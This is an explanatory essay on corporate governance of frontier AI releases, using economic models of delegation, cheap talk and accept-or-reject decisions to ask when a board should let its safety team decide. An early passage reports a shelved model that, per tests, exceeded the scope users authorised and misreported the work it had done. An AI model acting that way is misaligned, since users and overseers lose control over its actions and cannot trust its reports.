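# When should a board let its safety team decide on a release?

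## What does a board hand over when it lets a safety team decide on a release?

At a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day), the safety team tests each model and assesses its risks, so it knows the most about whether the model is safe enough to release. The board of directors answers for the company, but few directors could check the team's results even if they had the time. The board can take the team's advice and then decide, give the team the whole decision, or give it part of the decision. Economists have studied this choice since the late 1970s, often with divisional managers and bank branches in mind. In their terms, the board is a principal, the party that starts out with the right to decide, and the safety team is an agent, which has better information and possibly different wishes. Delegation means giving the agent the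 right to decide.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped a launch planned for October because internal tests showed that the model fell short of the company's safety standards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. It did worse on staying within the scope that users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it scored below the previous version on two safety evaluations, without naming them. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said. Rai gives Jain's reasons but doesn't say which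 person or body made the decision, so the case is not evidence for or against any way of dividing authority. It does give a fair idea of what a director would have to weigh.

A board might have to decide whether to release a similar model. Training is over and customers expect a launch. The directors have forty pages of results, better than last time on most tests and worse on two, and a paragraph giving the safety team's judgement that the model should wait. No director can rerun the tests or tell whether the drop on those two is noise or the first sign of something serious. The safety team's paragraph is the only part they can really use, and they have to decide how much weight to give it.

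### What the directors cannot check

If a board could verify the safety team's evidence, it could reach its own conclusion and would have no reason to care what the team wanted. *Information flows, organizational structure, and corporate governance* (Malenko, 2023), a survey of research on how information moves inside companies, distinguishes two obstacles to communication. The first is that technical knowledge takes time and attention to convey, and a listener without the background will miss some of it. The second is that the speaker and listener may have different interests. When the speaker wants a particular decision and the listener cannot verify a claim, the speaker has a reason to slant it and the listener has a reason to doubt it.

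Tutorials and better slides help directors understand the safety team's advice, but they do much less about the difference in interests. A director who understands every word may still wonder whether the team would have written the same thing whatever it had found. If the board and the team wanted exactly the same thing, the directors' ignorance would hardly matter, because they could follow the advice and lose nothing. The problem arises when the team has private information, which the board cannot observe, and also wants something different from the board.

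The severity of the problem depends on the kind of information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines hard information as information that the other party can verify immediately, without effort or expense, after receiving it. Soft information is information that the other party cannot verify, so passing it on amounts to making a suggestion. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) instead defines hard information as quantitative, easy to store, and independent of whoever collected it. The two definitions mostly agree in bank lending, where a credit score is hard information and a loan officer's impression of a shopkeeper is soft.

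An AI evaluation can produce a number that is easy to record but whose meaning a director can't verify. What a score of 71 on a test of deceptive behaviour means, for example, depends on whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, whether the model could recognise the test, and whether the test covers the situations that users will create. A director can verify the score but none of these conditions. Verifiability is the standard that matters for choosing who decides, and by that standard much of a safety report is soft information, even when it is expressed in numbers. Some of the report is hard information, such as a log showing that the model sent data to an outside server, provided that someone the board trusts can open the log.

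### False release and false block

The board can make the mistake of releasing an unsafe product (a false release) or withholding a safe one (a false block). When the evidence is ambiguous, there is some risk of each, and any rule that lowers one risk without adding information raises the other.

A little arithmetic shows how the costs enter. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the product is unsafe. Let *R* be the cost of a false release and *K* the cost of a false block, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Releasing then costs *pR* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*K*. Release is the better choice when *pR* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*K*, which is the same as

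*p* < *K* / (*R* + *K*).

To take invented numbers, if a false release is nine times as bad as a false block, the board should release only when the probability that the product is unsafe is below 10 per cent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the limit falls to 1 per cent. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the evidence and still disagree about the release, because they put different values on *R* and *K*.

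Wrongly blocking a model and wrongly releasing one have different consequences, mostly because a block is easier to reverse. Malenko points out, about decisions on timing in general, that a decision-maker can always act later than today but never earlier. A company that blocks a model in October can still release it in December. If it releases the model in October and runs it on its own servers, it can perhaps switch it off in December, but the harm from those two months remains. If it has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone needs to run a copy), it cannot recall them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Who Can Say No?*, a proposal for the governance of AI developers, that an irreversible decision can be controlled only before it takes effect.

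Blocking a release still has downsides. A wrongly blocked model earns nothing and helps nobody during the delay, and the lost months can't be recovered either. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that a laboratory which pauses while its rivals continue may lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. No single ratio of *R* to *K* suits every release. *R* and *K* may be close for a small update to a model already in use, but they are very far apart for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

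### Four ways to divide the decision

Boards can split the work of proposing, deciding and stopping in many ways. Four of them cover most of the ground:

- Under retained authority, the team advises, the board decides, and only the board can stop a release.
- Under full delegation, the team draws up the release plan and decides on it, and the board cannot stop it.
- Under limited delegation, the board first fixes a list of permitted options, the team proposes and decides within that list, and the board can stop only what it has left off.
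- Under a veto, one party proposes, and its proposal takes effect unless the other party stops it, without any right to choose something else instead.

Under full delegation, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent who holds the right to decide picks the option he prefers, and the principal cannot overrule him. This is stricter than everyday usage suggests. A manager who says "you decide" but steps in when she dislikes the answer has only asked for advice. Whether a real board can commit to never overruling its safety team is a separate problem.

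*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives the standard definition of limited delegation, in which the principal commits to a set of decisions and the agent chooses the one he likes best from that set. For a model release, the full set might include no release, access for a few vetted customers, general access, and publication of the weights. A board could rule out publishing the weights and let the team choose among the other options.

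Ruling out an option protects a manager from a worker's self-interest, but it also wastes some of the worker's knowledge. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which a manager can let a worker choose among three projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knows the circumstances. When their interests clash, a self-interested worker picks C, which gives the manager 10 points. If the manager has ruled out C, the worker picks B instead, and the manager gets 80. In other circumstances, C is best for both of them and gives the manager 100. If C is ruled out in those circumstances, the worker's best remaining choice gives the manager 10.

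The safety team may hold a veto over launches that product executives propose, or the board may hold one over launches that the safety team proposes. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to win an argument. They stress the difference between stopping a release and recommending that someone else stop it. A recommendation, however forcefully worded, therefore belongs under retained authority. A veto lets a safety team block a release but not approve one that the executives have blocked, so it gives the team no power to correct the executives when they are too cautious.

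### Formal and real authority

The list above describes who has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call that right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, the effective control over what the organisation does. Different people often hold the two. In Aghion and Tirole's example, shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

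In their explanation, a principal need not be lazy to approve every proposal. She knows that some of the available projects would be disastrous, but she can't tell which. The agent can, and he proposes the project he likes best. It may not be the one she would have picked with his knowledge, but it is at least tolerable to her. If she rejects it and picks another blindly, she may choose a disastrous one, so she keeps approving his proposals for as long as she stays uninformed. Likewise, an uninformed board that always accepts its safety team's proposal keeps formal authority, but the team has real authority.

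A board has reason to defer to its safety team only when the board is poorly informed and the team's aims are reasonably close to its own. If it believes the team would approve almost anything, it would do better to block the release, since it understands that option without the team's help. Timing also matters. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board that first hears of a model a week before launch is in much the same position.

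It is hard to tell from the outside who holds real authority. A board that approves twenty proposals in a row may not have understood any of them, or its safety team may have known what the board would refuse and never proposed it. In the second case, the board's formal right to refuse still had a large influence on what the team proposed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. This is more informative than counting stops, although the count would also be low for a team that anticipates the board well. Conversely, a team may have a formal right to block a release but be unable to use it, because the executives control its access to the model or the number of days it has for testing.

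How much a board gives up therefore depends on how much it knows. A board that would have approved every proposal gives up its formal right to decide and the chance to intervene on the rare occasion when it learns something, but most of its release decisions would be the same. A board with its own knowledge of the releases gives up much more. Delegation may also change how hard the team investigates, a separate effect that Aghion and Tirole designed their model to study.

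### Bias, and the price of each choice

The remaining piece is the difference in wishes. Bias, written *b*, is the gap between what the team wants and what the board would want with the same information. It is positive when the team leans toward release and negative when it leans toward caution. (In Aghion and Tirole's paper the letter *b* stands for something else, the agent's private benefit from a project.)

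Bias is only the disagreement that remains when the board and the team have the same information. Suppose the board would release at any probability of harm below 10 per cent, and the team only below 2 per cent. If both know that the probability is 5 per cent, the board wants to release and the team does not, and that disagreement is bias, with *b* negative. If the board believes the probability is 5 per cent but the team has found out that it is 30 per cent, they also disagree, but only because the team is better informed, and the board would agree if it had the team's information. The two cases look alike to the board. Bias does not imply bad faith. A team may sincerely give false releases more weight than the board does, or it may be influenced by a launch bonus.

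Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, following Jensen and Meckling (1992), describe the choice as one between a loss of control, if the board delegates the decision, and a loss of information, if it doesn't. If the board gives the decision to the cautious team, the team will block the model at 5 per cent, which the board would not have done. The board has lost control in the sense that the team used everything it knows to pursue goals slightly different from the board's.

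If the board keeps the decision, it has to rely on the team's advice to learn what the team knows. The team knows that the board's limit is 10 per cent, so when the true figure is 5 per cent it has a reason to say 15. The directors know this but cannot tell an inflated 15 from an honest one, so they have to discount both. Sometimes they will then release a model that the team was right to warn them about. This loss of information affects even a board whose own aims are what they should be. It applies only to soft information, since a team with verifiable proof could show it to the board.

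Four lines of economic theory address this problem. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* began the study of how much discretion to give an informed agent. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) modelled a better-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then acts. Economists call such advice cheap talk when it costs nothing to give, cannot be verified and binds nobody. Aghion and Tirole asked who bothers to become informed. Wouter Dessein (2002) compared delegation with cheap talk and asked when a principal should prefer each.

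## When does handing over the decision beat asking for advice?

A company can release a model more or less widely, and with more or fewer safeguards. Put every possible release on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no release and 1 means access for everyone with no special safeguards. Access for a few vetted customers might sit at 0.2, and general access behind strict filters at 0.6. Let *x* be the point on the scale that the board would choose if it knew everything the safety team knows, so that a low *x* means a dangerous model. The team knows *x* and the board doesn't. (A bare choice between releasing and blocking, with nothing in between, needs separate treatment.)

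Crawford and Sobel's model of advice allows quite general preferences, but economists mostly use its simplest example. The board considers every value of *x* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it chooses release *a*, it loses (*a* − *x*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The team has a bias *b*, which both sides know, and loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so it prefers a release of *x* + *b*. If *b* is 0.2 and *x* is 0.3, a release of 0.3 is best for the board, but the team would prefer 0.5. The team knows *x* and sends the board a message, and the board then picks the release that looks best to it.

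The steps below assume a team that leans toward release, only because positive numbers are easier to work with. The same argument applies to a cautious team with the signs reversed.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the team reports *x* honestly and the board follows the report. If the right release is 0.3 but the team wants 0.5, it will report 0.5 to get it. The board can respond by subtracting 0.2 from every report, but then the team can still get 0.5 by adding 0.4. If the board subtracts 0.4, the team will add 0.6.

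*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), a paper about financial advisers who earn commission on the products they recommend, gives the general argument for why the team won't keep to a code that always lets the board work out *x* exactly. In any such code, each value of *x* has its own message. When the true value is 0, the team wants the release set at *b*, so it can send the message that belongs to *b*, and the board will set the release there. The honest message would have left the team with a loss of *b*². The team can gain by misreporting in the same way at almost every other value of *x*.

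A biased team can still be honest if it has no way to exaggerate slightly. In an example from *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024), *x* can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a team that sees 0 will claim 1/4, because the lie brings the decision within 1/16 of the team's ideal, while the truth leaves it 3/16 away. With a bias of 1/10, the team would tell the truth, because that leaves the decision 1/10 from its ideal and the smallest possible lie leaves it 3/20 away. As the steps between possible values get smaller, the team has reason to lie again, and the dangers of an AI model seldom come in steps as large as a quarter of the scale.

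### What the team can still report

The team can credibly tell the board which range *x* lies in. Every value in the range is equally likely, so the board picks the midpoint.

To see why only ranges work, take any two releases that the board might choose after hearing different messages. At one value of *x*, the team is indifferent between them. It prefers the narrower release below that value and the wider one above it. The values of *x* that lead to each release therefore form an unbroken stretch, and the board learns only which stretch *x* is in. Wolitzky's version of the proof also shows that any two of these releases must lie further apart than the bias, so only a limited number fit on the scale. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem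 still holds.

The team's indifference also determines where the ranges end. At the boundary between two ranges, the team's ideal, *x* + *b*, has to lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints. A line of algebra turns this into a rule: each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has length *L*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* ranges are possible only when

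2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The team's advice can distinguish two ranges only if the team's bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the advice conveys nothing.

At *b* = 0.2, the two ranges run from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. The team can credibly tell the board only which range the right release falls in, and the board responds with 0.05 for the lower range or 0.55 for the upper one. If the team knows the right release is 0.9, it can't convince the board of that, so the board still chooses 0.55.

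The vague range is always at the end toward which the team leans. When a team that wants wide releases recommends holding back, the board can believe it and learns a lot. A cautious team with a bias of −0.2 has two ranges, 0 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. It warns the board about nine models in ten, so the board learns little from a warning but can believe the team when it approves a wide release.

There is also always an equilibrium (a pair of habits that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which the advice contains no information. If the board ignores the team's reports, the team loses nothing by writing the same report every time, and if the reports are all the same, the board is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and even a board and a team with identical aims could get stuck in it.

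The comparison below uses the equilibrium with the most ranges, so it shows advice at its best. Crawford and Sobel showed that both sides prefer this equilibrium before the team learns *x*. Wolitzky reports a later argument, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), for expecting them to reach it. If a team that leans toward release admits that nothing should go out, the board should believe it, since the team is unlikely to make that up. In the uniform example, only this equilibrium leaves the team with nothing to gain from such an admission.

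### The two losses compared

With *N* ranges, the board's average loss under retained authority is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the board would lose if the *N* ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. With a single range, the formula gives 1/12, or about 0.083, which is what the board loses by deciding with no information. (Ottaviani prints the first term as 1/(12*N*), which looks like a slip, because adding up the losses over his own ranges gives *N*² instead of *N*.) If the board delegates, the team always chooses *x* + *b*, so the board loses *b*² whatever *x* is.

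| Bias *b* | Ranges the team can report | Board's loss with advice | Board's loss with delegation | Better for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | Delegation |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | Delegation |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | Delegation |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 | Delegation |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | Retained authority |

Ottaviani shows that, in this example, delegation beats asking for advice whenever the advice would contain any information. More surprisingly, delegation also wins at a bias of 0.27. At that level the board can't believe anything the team says, but it still does better to let the team decide than to decide uninformed.

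The order reverses at *b* = 1/√12, about 0.29. That number is the standard deviation of *x*, a measure of how far off the board would typically be if it always chose 0.5. A board that gets no usable advice should therefore delegate if the team's bias is smaller than the error the board would make by guessing. (These formulas let the team go past the top of the scale. If 1 is a hard limit, the loss from delegation at *b* = 0.2 drops from 0.040 to about 0.035, which slightly strengthens the case for delegating.)

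Delegation has its largest relative advantage when the bias is very small. At *b* = 0.01, the board's loss is 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation. The loss from advice shrinks roughly in proportion to *b*, while the loss from delegation shrinks in proportion to *b*². Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof give much the same intuition, that a biased agent's reports are distorted by an order of magnitude more than his decisions would be.

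In this model, the board knows how the team writes its reports, and its choices are right on average. It loses only because of what it can't find out. When the board keeps the decision, the team loses as much as the board plus *b*², for a total of about 0.10 at a bias of 0.2. If the team could commit to honest reports, the board would always choose *x* and the team would lose only 0.04. But the board wouldn't believe that promise, because the team would want to break it as soon as it saw the results.

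### Bias relative to uncertainty

The result doesn't require a uniform distribution or squared losses, which just make the arithmetic easier. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) proves more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask him for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. According to Ottaviani, the proof covers a range of distributions, provided losses are symmetric and convex (growing faster as the error grows) and the bias is small enough.

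Whether a bias counts as small depends on how much the board already knows. Suppose a board is considering a minor update and is sure that the right release lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it ignores the team and picks 0.5, it loses 0.0033 on average. If it delegates to a team with a bias of 0.1, it loses 0.010, three times as much. But for an unfamiliar model that could belong anywhere on the scale, ignoring the team would lose 0.083 on average, so delegating to the same team is much better. On this reasoning, a board should decide routine releases itself and delegate unfamiliar ones. Many directors would probably do the reverse, and they may have a good reason, since releasing an unfamiliar model by mistake may also be disastrous.

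When the board delegates the decision, the team can act on everything it knows, because nobody will use the information against it. Ottaviani describes delegation as a way for a principal to commit to decisions she would not make once she had the facts, so it works only if the board keeps its promise to let the team decide.

In this model, a board that always approves the team's proposals also loses only *b*². Ottaviani then considers a team that is unsure what kind of board it faces. The board is sceptical with probability *p* and otherwise takes reports literally. He finds an equilibrium in which the team always reports *x* + *b*/(1 − *p*). With a bias of 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, the team adds 0.4 to every report. A sceptical board subtracts the 0.4 and learns *x* exactly, but a literal board loses 0.16, four times what it would lose by delegating.

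The inflation required for that result grows as credulous boards become rarer. If only one board in twenty is credulous, the team has to add 4 to a number that should lie between 0 and 1, and it's hard to imagine a safety report in which that would mean anything. The result therefore undermines the argument about ranges less than it seems to, even though the slightest chance of a credulous board brings full information back in the model. It suggests that advice may convey more than the basic model allows when some directors are trusting, but gives less reason to expect exact information from a team facing a sceptical board.

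### How large the losses can get

The loss from delegation grows without limit as the bias grows. It is 0.25 at *b* = 0.5 and 1 at *b* = 1. The loss from keeping authority never exceeds 0.083 because, as Malenko explains, the principal at worst makes an uninformed decision aimed at her own goals. If a board suspects that the team's aims are far from its own, it should keep the decision.

The risk of a catastrophic mistake does not always favor keeping the decision with the board, because handing it over can make the worst error smaller. The limit of 0.083 applies only to the average loss. At a bias of 0.2, a team with full authority misses the board's ideal by exactly 0.2 every time. If the board keeps the decision, it chooses 0.55 for every model whose right release lies between 0.1 and 1. When the right release is just above 0.1, the board overshoots by about 0.45, more than twice the team's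 error.

Delegation becomes more attractive when large errors matter disproportionately. Malenko draws this conclusion from Dessein's work for more risk-averse principals, and a small change to the example illustrates it. If losses grow with the fourth power of the error, doubling an error multiplies the loss by sixteen. At *b* = 0.2, the board then loses 0.0074 with advice and 0.0016 with delegation. The loss from advice is now more than four and a half times the loss from delegation, up from about one and a half times. Delegation also beats advice up to a bias of 0.33, rather than 0.29.

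### When a release that is too wide costs more

All of these calculations treat a release that is too wide as no worse than one that is too narrow by the same distance, which is plainly wrong for a dangerous model. Dessein's theorem, as Ottaviani states it, requires symmetric losses, so it doesn't settle this case. The same steps still work with unequal losses, though. The figures below come from repeating those steps with an invented ratio between the two losses, not from any published result.

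Suppose the board loses nine times as much from going too far as from falling short by the same distance, and the team weighs errors the same way around its own ideal. A board with no information would then choose 0.25 instead of 0.5 and lose about 0.188 on average.

| Bias *b* | Board's loss with advice | Board's loss with delegation | Better for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 (cautious) | 0.188 | 0.040 | Delegation |
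| −0.10 (cautious) | 0.087 | 0.010 | Delegation |
| 0.10 (leans toward release) | 0.087 | 0.090 | Retained authority, narrowly |
| 0.20 (leans toward release) | 0.188 | 0.360 | Retained authority |

Malenko's survey reports that only the size of the bias matters for a one-off choice of scale, while its direction matters for choices about timing. When losses are unequal, direction matters for scale too. A team that leans toward release always overshoots, and a cautious team always falls short. An overshoot is weighted nine times as heavily as a shortfall of the same size, but the loss from taking advice is the same with either team. The board should therefore stop delegating to a team that leans toward release once its bias passes about 0.10, but it can keep delegating to a cautious team until the bias reaches about 0.43.

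In the third row, the team's advice is informative and the board does better to use it than to delegate. This combination never occurs with equal losses. But if the team treats overshooting and falling short of its own ideal as equally bad, its advice becomes less informative, the board's loss with advice rises to 0.161, and delegation is again the better choice. The order in the other three rows is the same under either assumption.

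A larger penalty for overshooting widens the contrast. If overshooting is penalized 400 times as heavily as falling short, the board loses 1.0 by delegating to a team with a release bias of only 0.05, but about 0.30 by deciding without any information. It loses 0.0025 by delegating to a team that is too cautious by 0.05. However high the penalty, a board that keeps the decision can limit its average loss to 1/3 by blocking everything.

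The possibility of catastrophe is a strong reason to keep the decision from a team that leans even slightly toward release. It is also a reason to give the decision to a team that is somewhat too cautious, because an uninformed board would have to be even more cautious. Both conclusions depend on blocking the release being a tolerable option. A board deciding on a security fix for a model already in use may have no safe choice, and then blocking no longer limits its losses. The first conclusion also weakens if the board can delegate partially by capping how widely the team may release.

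### When the team sees only part of the risk

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's comparison also assumes that both sides know the bias, that the agent knows everything relevant, and that the principal knows only what the agent tells her. But a board may be unsure which way its team leans. They note that communication may then become more informative, and that either delegating or asking for advice can be better. The board may also know things the team doesn't, such as how a large customer plans to use the model, and some of that knowledge could go unused if the team decides.

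The hardest assumption to accept about an AI release is that the safety team knows everything. The team runs a limited set of tests over a few weeks and can't observe what millions of users will try.

Suppose the right release depends partly on what the team has measured and partly on something nobody can observe yet, and that the board and the team would make the same allowance for the unknown part. With squared losses, the unknown part then adds its variance to the board's expected loss whoever decides, which is 0.04 if its standard deviation is 0.2. The team's uncertainty about the unknown part is therefore not in itself a reason for the board to keep the decision, because the board can't observe it either.

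Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, studied a more general version of the problem, in which the adviser knows only some of the factors that matter. They found that the missing knowledge can worsen the advice or improve it, even to the point of full honesty, depending on a quantity they call the effective bias.

An example simpler than their model gives some idea of how this could happen. Suppose a team leans toward release by 0.1 more than the board on the dangers it can measure, but wants a safety margin 0.1 larger than the board does for the dangers it can't. The two differences cancel, so the team wants the same release that the board would choose with the same test results, and it has no reason to slant its report. If the team instead wanted a margin 0.1 smaller than the board's, the differences would add up to 0.2, and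 its advice would be worse than a comparison of the measured dangers alone would suggest.

Agastya and colleagues also found that, with squared losses or a symmetrically distributed unknown, the quality of the advice doesn't depend on how risky the unknown part is. Greater unmeasured risk in a model therefore doesn't make the report on it less honest. But under the same conditions, they found that neither delegation nor retained authority is better in general, however close the two sides' preferences are, so Dessein's theorem doesn't hold in general even at very small biases, where it looked safest.

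This result means that a board can't justify delegation simply by saying that the safety team shares its aims. The board would also have to know how the team allows for dangers that its tests can't detect, and whether the board would make the same allowance. The result doesn't mean that advice is usually better.

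## Does the answer change when the only choice is to release or not?

In many release decisions, the executives have already settled who gets access and with which safeguards, so the board can only approve the launch plan or stop it. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analysed decisions of this kind, such as those on mortgage applications, investment projects and journal submissions. Their answer differs from Dessein's. If the team's advice is worth following, a board with no information of its own does equally well by following it or by delegating the decision. If the advice isn't worth following, delegating is strictly worse.

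### The team's cutoff

A model is either safe or unsafe, and before testing, the board and the team agree that it is safe with probability *q*. The board gains *K* from releasing a safe model and loses *R* from releasing an unsafe one. Blocking yields nothing in either case. *K* and *R* are the same as in the earlier arithmetic on false blocks and false releases, since a board that blocks a safe model forgoes *K*. The team also loses *R* from an unsafe release but gains *K* + *b* from a safe one. The bias *b* is therefore now an extra benefit in the same units as *K*, rather than a distance on a scale, and it can be well above 1.

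The team's tests produce a score *s* between 0 and 1, which the board doesn't see. In the version of the setup that is easiest to solve, the probability density of a score is 2*s* for a safe model and 2(1 − *s*) for an unsafe one. A score of 0.5 is uninformative, a safe model is four times as likely as an unsafe one to score 0.8, and scores close to 0 or 1 leave little doubt about whether the model is safe.

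Suppose the team has the right to decide. After seeing *s*, it releases the model if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

*qs*(*K* + *b*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*R*.

Rearranging gives *s*/(1 − *s*) ≥ *T*(*b*), where

*T*(*b*) = (1 − *q*)*R* / [*q*(*K* + *b*)].

The team requires evidence of strength *T*(*b*), meaning that the score must be at least *T*(*b*) times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. It therefore releases whenever *s* is at or above the cutoff *t* = *T*(*b*)/(1 + *T*(*b*)), which falls as the bias *b* grows. Equivalently, it releases when the probability of safety is at least *R*/(*R* + *K* + *b*), whereas the board would require *R*/(*R* + *K*) if it could see the score.

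### When the board follows a recommendation

Now suppose the board keeps the decision, and the team recommends release exactly when it would have released the model itself. A board that hears "release" learns only that the score was at or above *t*. A safe model reaches that cutoff with probability 1 − *t*², and an unsafe one with probability (1 − *t*)². If the board follows every recommendation, its average payoff is

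*qK*(1 − *t*²) − (1 − *q*)*R*(1 − *t*)².

A board that would otherwise block the model should follow the team as long as this is not negative. Substituting the team's cutoff for *t* turns the condition into a limit on the bias:

*b* ≤ *K* × [(1 − *q*)*R* + *qK*] / [(1 − *q*)*R* − *qK*].

The denominator is the expected loss from releasing the model untested minus the expected gain. If the board would have released the model anyway, there is no limit. A team that leans toward release says "no" only when the evidence is worse than the board would have needed to block the release, so the board has no reason to ignore the team's "no".

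The team has no reason to misreport to a board that follows its recommendations, because each one produces the outcome the team wants. Asking for more detail doesn't help the board, because every report still leads to a release or a block, and the team will write whichever report is most likely to get the outcome it prefers. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that any informative equilibrium with a richer set of messages gives both sides the same payoffs as one with just "accept" and "reject".

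When the board follows the safety team's advice, it releases the same models that the team would release under delegation. When the team's bias is above the limit, the board blocks every release and gets a payoff of zero, while delegation would give it a negative payoff.

### A worked example

The figures below come from putting invented payoffs into these formulas and do not appear in the paper. If the chance of safety is 0.7, the gain from a safe release is 1, and the loss from an unsafe one is 4, releasing without advice would give the board 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, so an uninformed board would block. With the team's evidence, it would want to be at least 80 per cent sure of safety before releasing.

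| Bias *b* | Chance of safety at which the team releases | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Board's payoff if the team's choice stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 14% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 67% | 79% | 29% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50% | 91% | 49% | 0.05 |
| 3.8 | 45% | 93% | 54% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 60% | −0.06 |

In the third row, the team recommends any model that it considers at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. The directors see only the recommendation, not the probability. Recommended models are safe 81 per cent of the time on average, just above the 80 per cent the directors require, so they approve all of them, including those they would refuse if they knew the team's estimate. At a bias of 3.8, the average falls to exactly 80 per cent and the advice is of no use to the board. At any higher bias, the board does better to block every model the team recommends.

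Noisy tests hurt the board more than bias does in this example. A board that knew for certain which models were safe would get 0.7. With an unbiased team and noisy tests, it gets only 0.26, and a bias of 1 lowers that by less than 0.06. A board with a mildly biased team would probably gain more from better tests than from a team without bias.

Garfagnini and colleagues also ask what a team with too large a bias would do if it could commit in advance to a stricter standard. With a bias of 5, the team is ignored and gets nothing. If it could commit to behaving like a team with a bias of 3.8, the board would follow it, and the team would gain about 3.3 by its own measure. It would have no reason to commit to anything stricter. The board would gain nothing, because 3.8 is the bias at which it is indifferent between following the team and ignoring it. A safety team's promise to tighten its standards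 can therefore be sincere and enforceable without benefiting the board.

### Why this departs from Dessein

On the continuous scale, the team exaggerates because the board can adjust for its bias. A board with only two options can't make a small adjustment, so it has to accept or reject the recommendation. The team gains nothing from exaggerating to a board that accepts.

When a board takes advice and chooses from a scale, the team's bias makes it lose only information. If it can only release or not, the bias leads it to approve too many unsafe models, just as it would if the team decided, so keeping the formal right to decide doesn't protect the board from the loss of control.

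When the only choice is to release or not, delegating can't do better than keeping the decision. A board that keeps the decision can get the same result as delegation by approving whatever the team recommends, and it would refuse only when refusing is better for it. This reasoning fails when the choice is on a scale, because the board would adjust any honest recommendation instead of approving it.

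Garfagnini and colleagues go further and conclude that delegation is a bad idea whenever advice is uninformative, a result they call "fully general". This is true when there are only two options, but not in the uniform example, where the options lie on a scale and delegation was still better at a bias of 0.27.

Advice and delegation can also lead to the same outcome when there are more than two options and the team still has to gather its evidence. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) studied an expert who must put effort into gathering information before choosing among any finite number of actions. The expert and the principal want the same thing but start with different beliefs, and the principal chooses her expert with those beliefs in mind. They find an equilibrium in which the principal follows every recommendation, so the outcome is the same as if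 the expert had decided. This result depends on each action being either right or wrong. If an action could be nearly right, as on a continuous scale, the principal would be tempted to adjust the recommendation whenever she and the expert disagreed.

That condition helps show which release decisions the result covers. A decision to approve or stop a fixed launch plan fits the condition well. A choice between no release, access for vetted customers and general access fits it less well, because vetted access may be nearly right even when one of the other two options is best. If a team known to lean toward release recommends general access, the board could choose vetted access instead, which would give the team a reason to slant its advice.

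Advice can match delegation in other settings too. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied a setting with many possible actions and much that is unknown about them. They found an equilibrium in which advice leads to exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. In a model of corporate boards, Chakraborty and Yilmaz found that who holds authority makes no difference if the board is designed well enough to reach consensus with management. The advantage Dessein found for delegation is therefore less robust than the scale example suggests, but none of these results gives a board a reason to prefer keeping the decision.

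### How larger harms change the tolerable bias

If the loss from an unsafe release in the worked example rises from 4 to 10, the largest bias the board can tolerate falls from 3.8 to about 1.6. The board now wants to be 91 per cent sure that the release is safe, and it stops listening to a team that would release when less than 79 per cent sure. With a loss of 4, it would have accepted a team that released when 45 per cent sure.

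The limit never falls below *K*, the board's own gain from a safe release, however large the harm. With a loss of 100, it is still 1.05. The team suffers the same loss as the board, so it becomes more careful as the harm grows, but its advice also becomes less valuable. An unbiased team is worth 0.26 to the board at a loss of 4, 0.13 at a loss of 10, and under 0.02 at a loss of 100, where it would clear fewer than one in twenty safe models.

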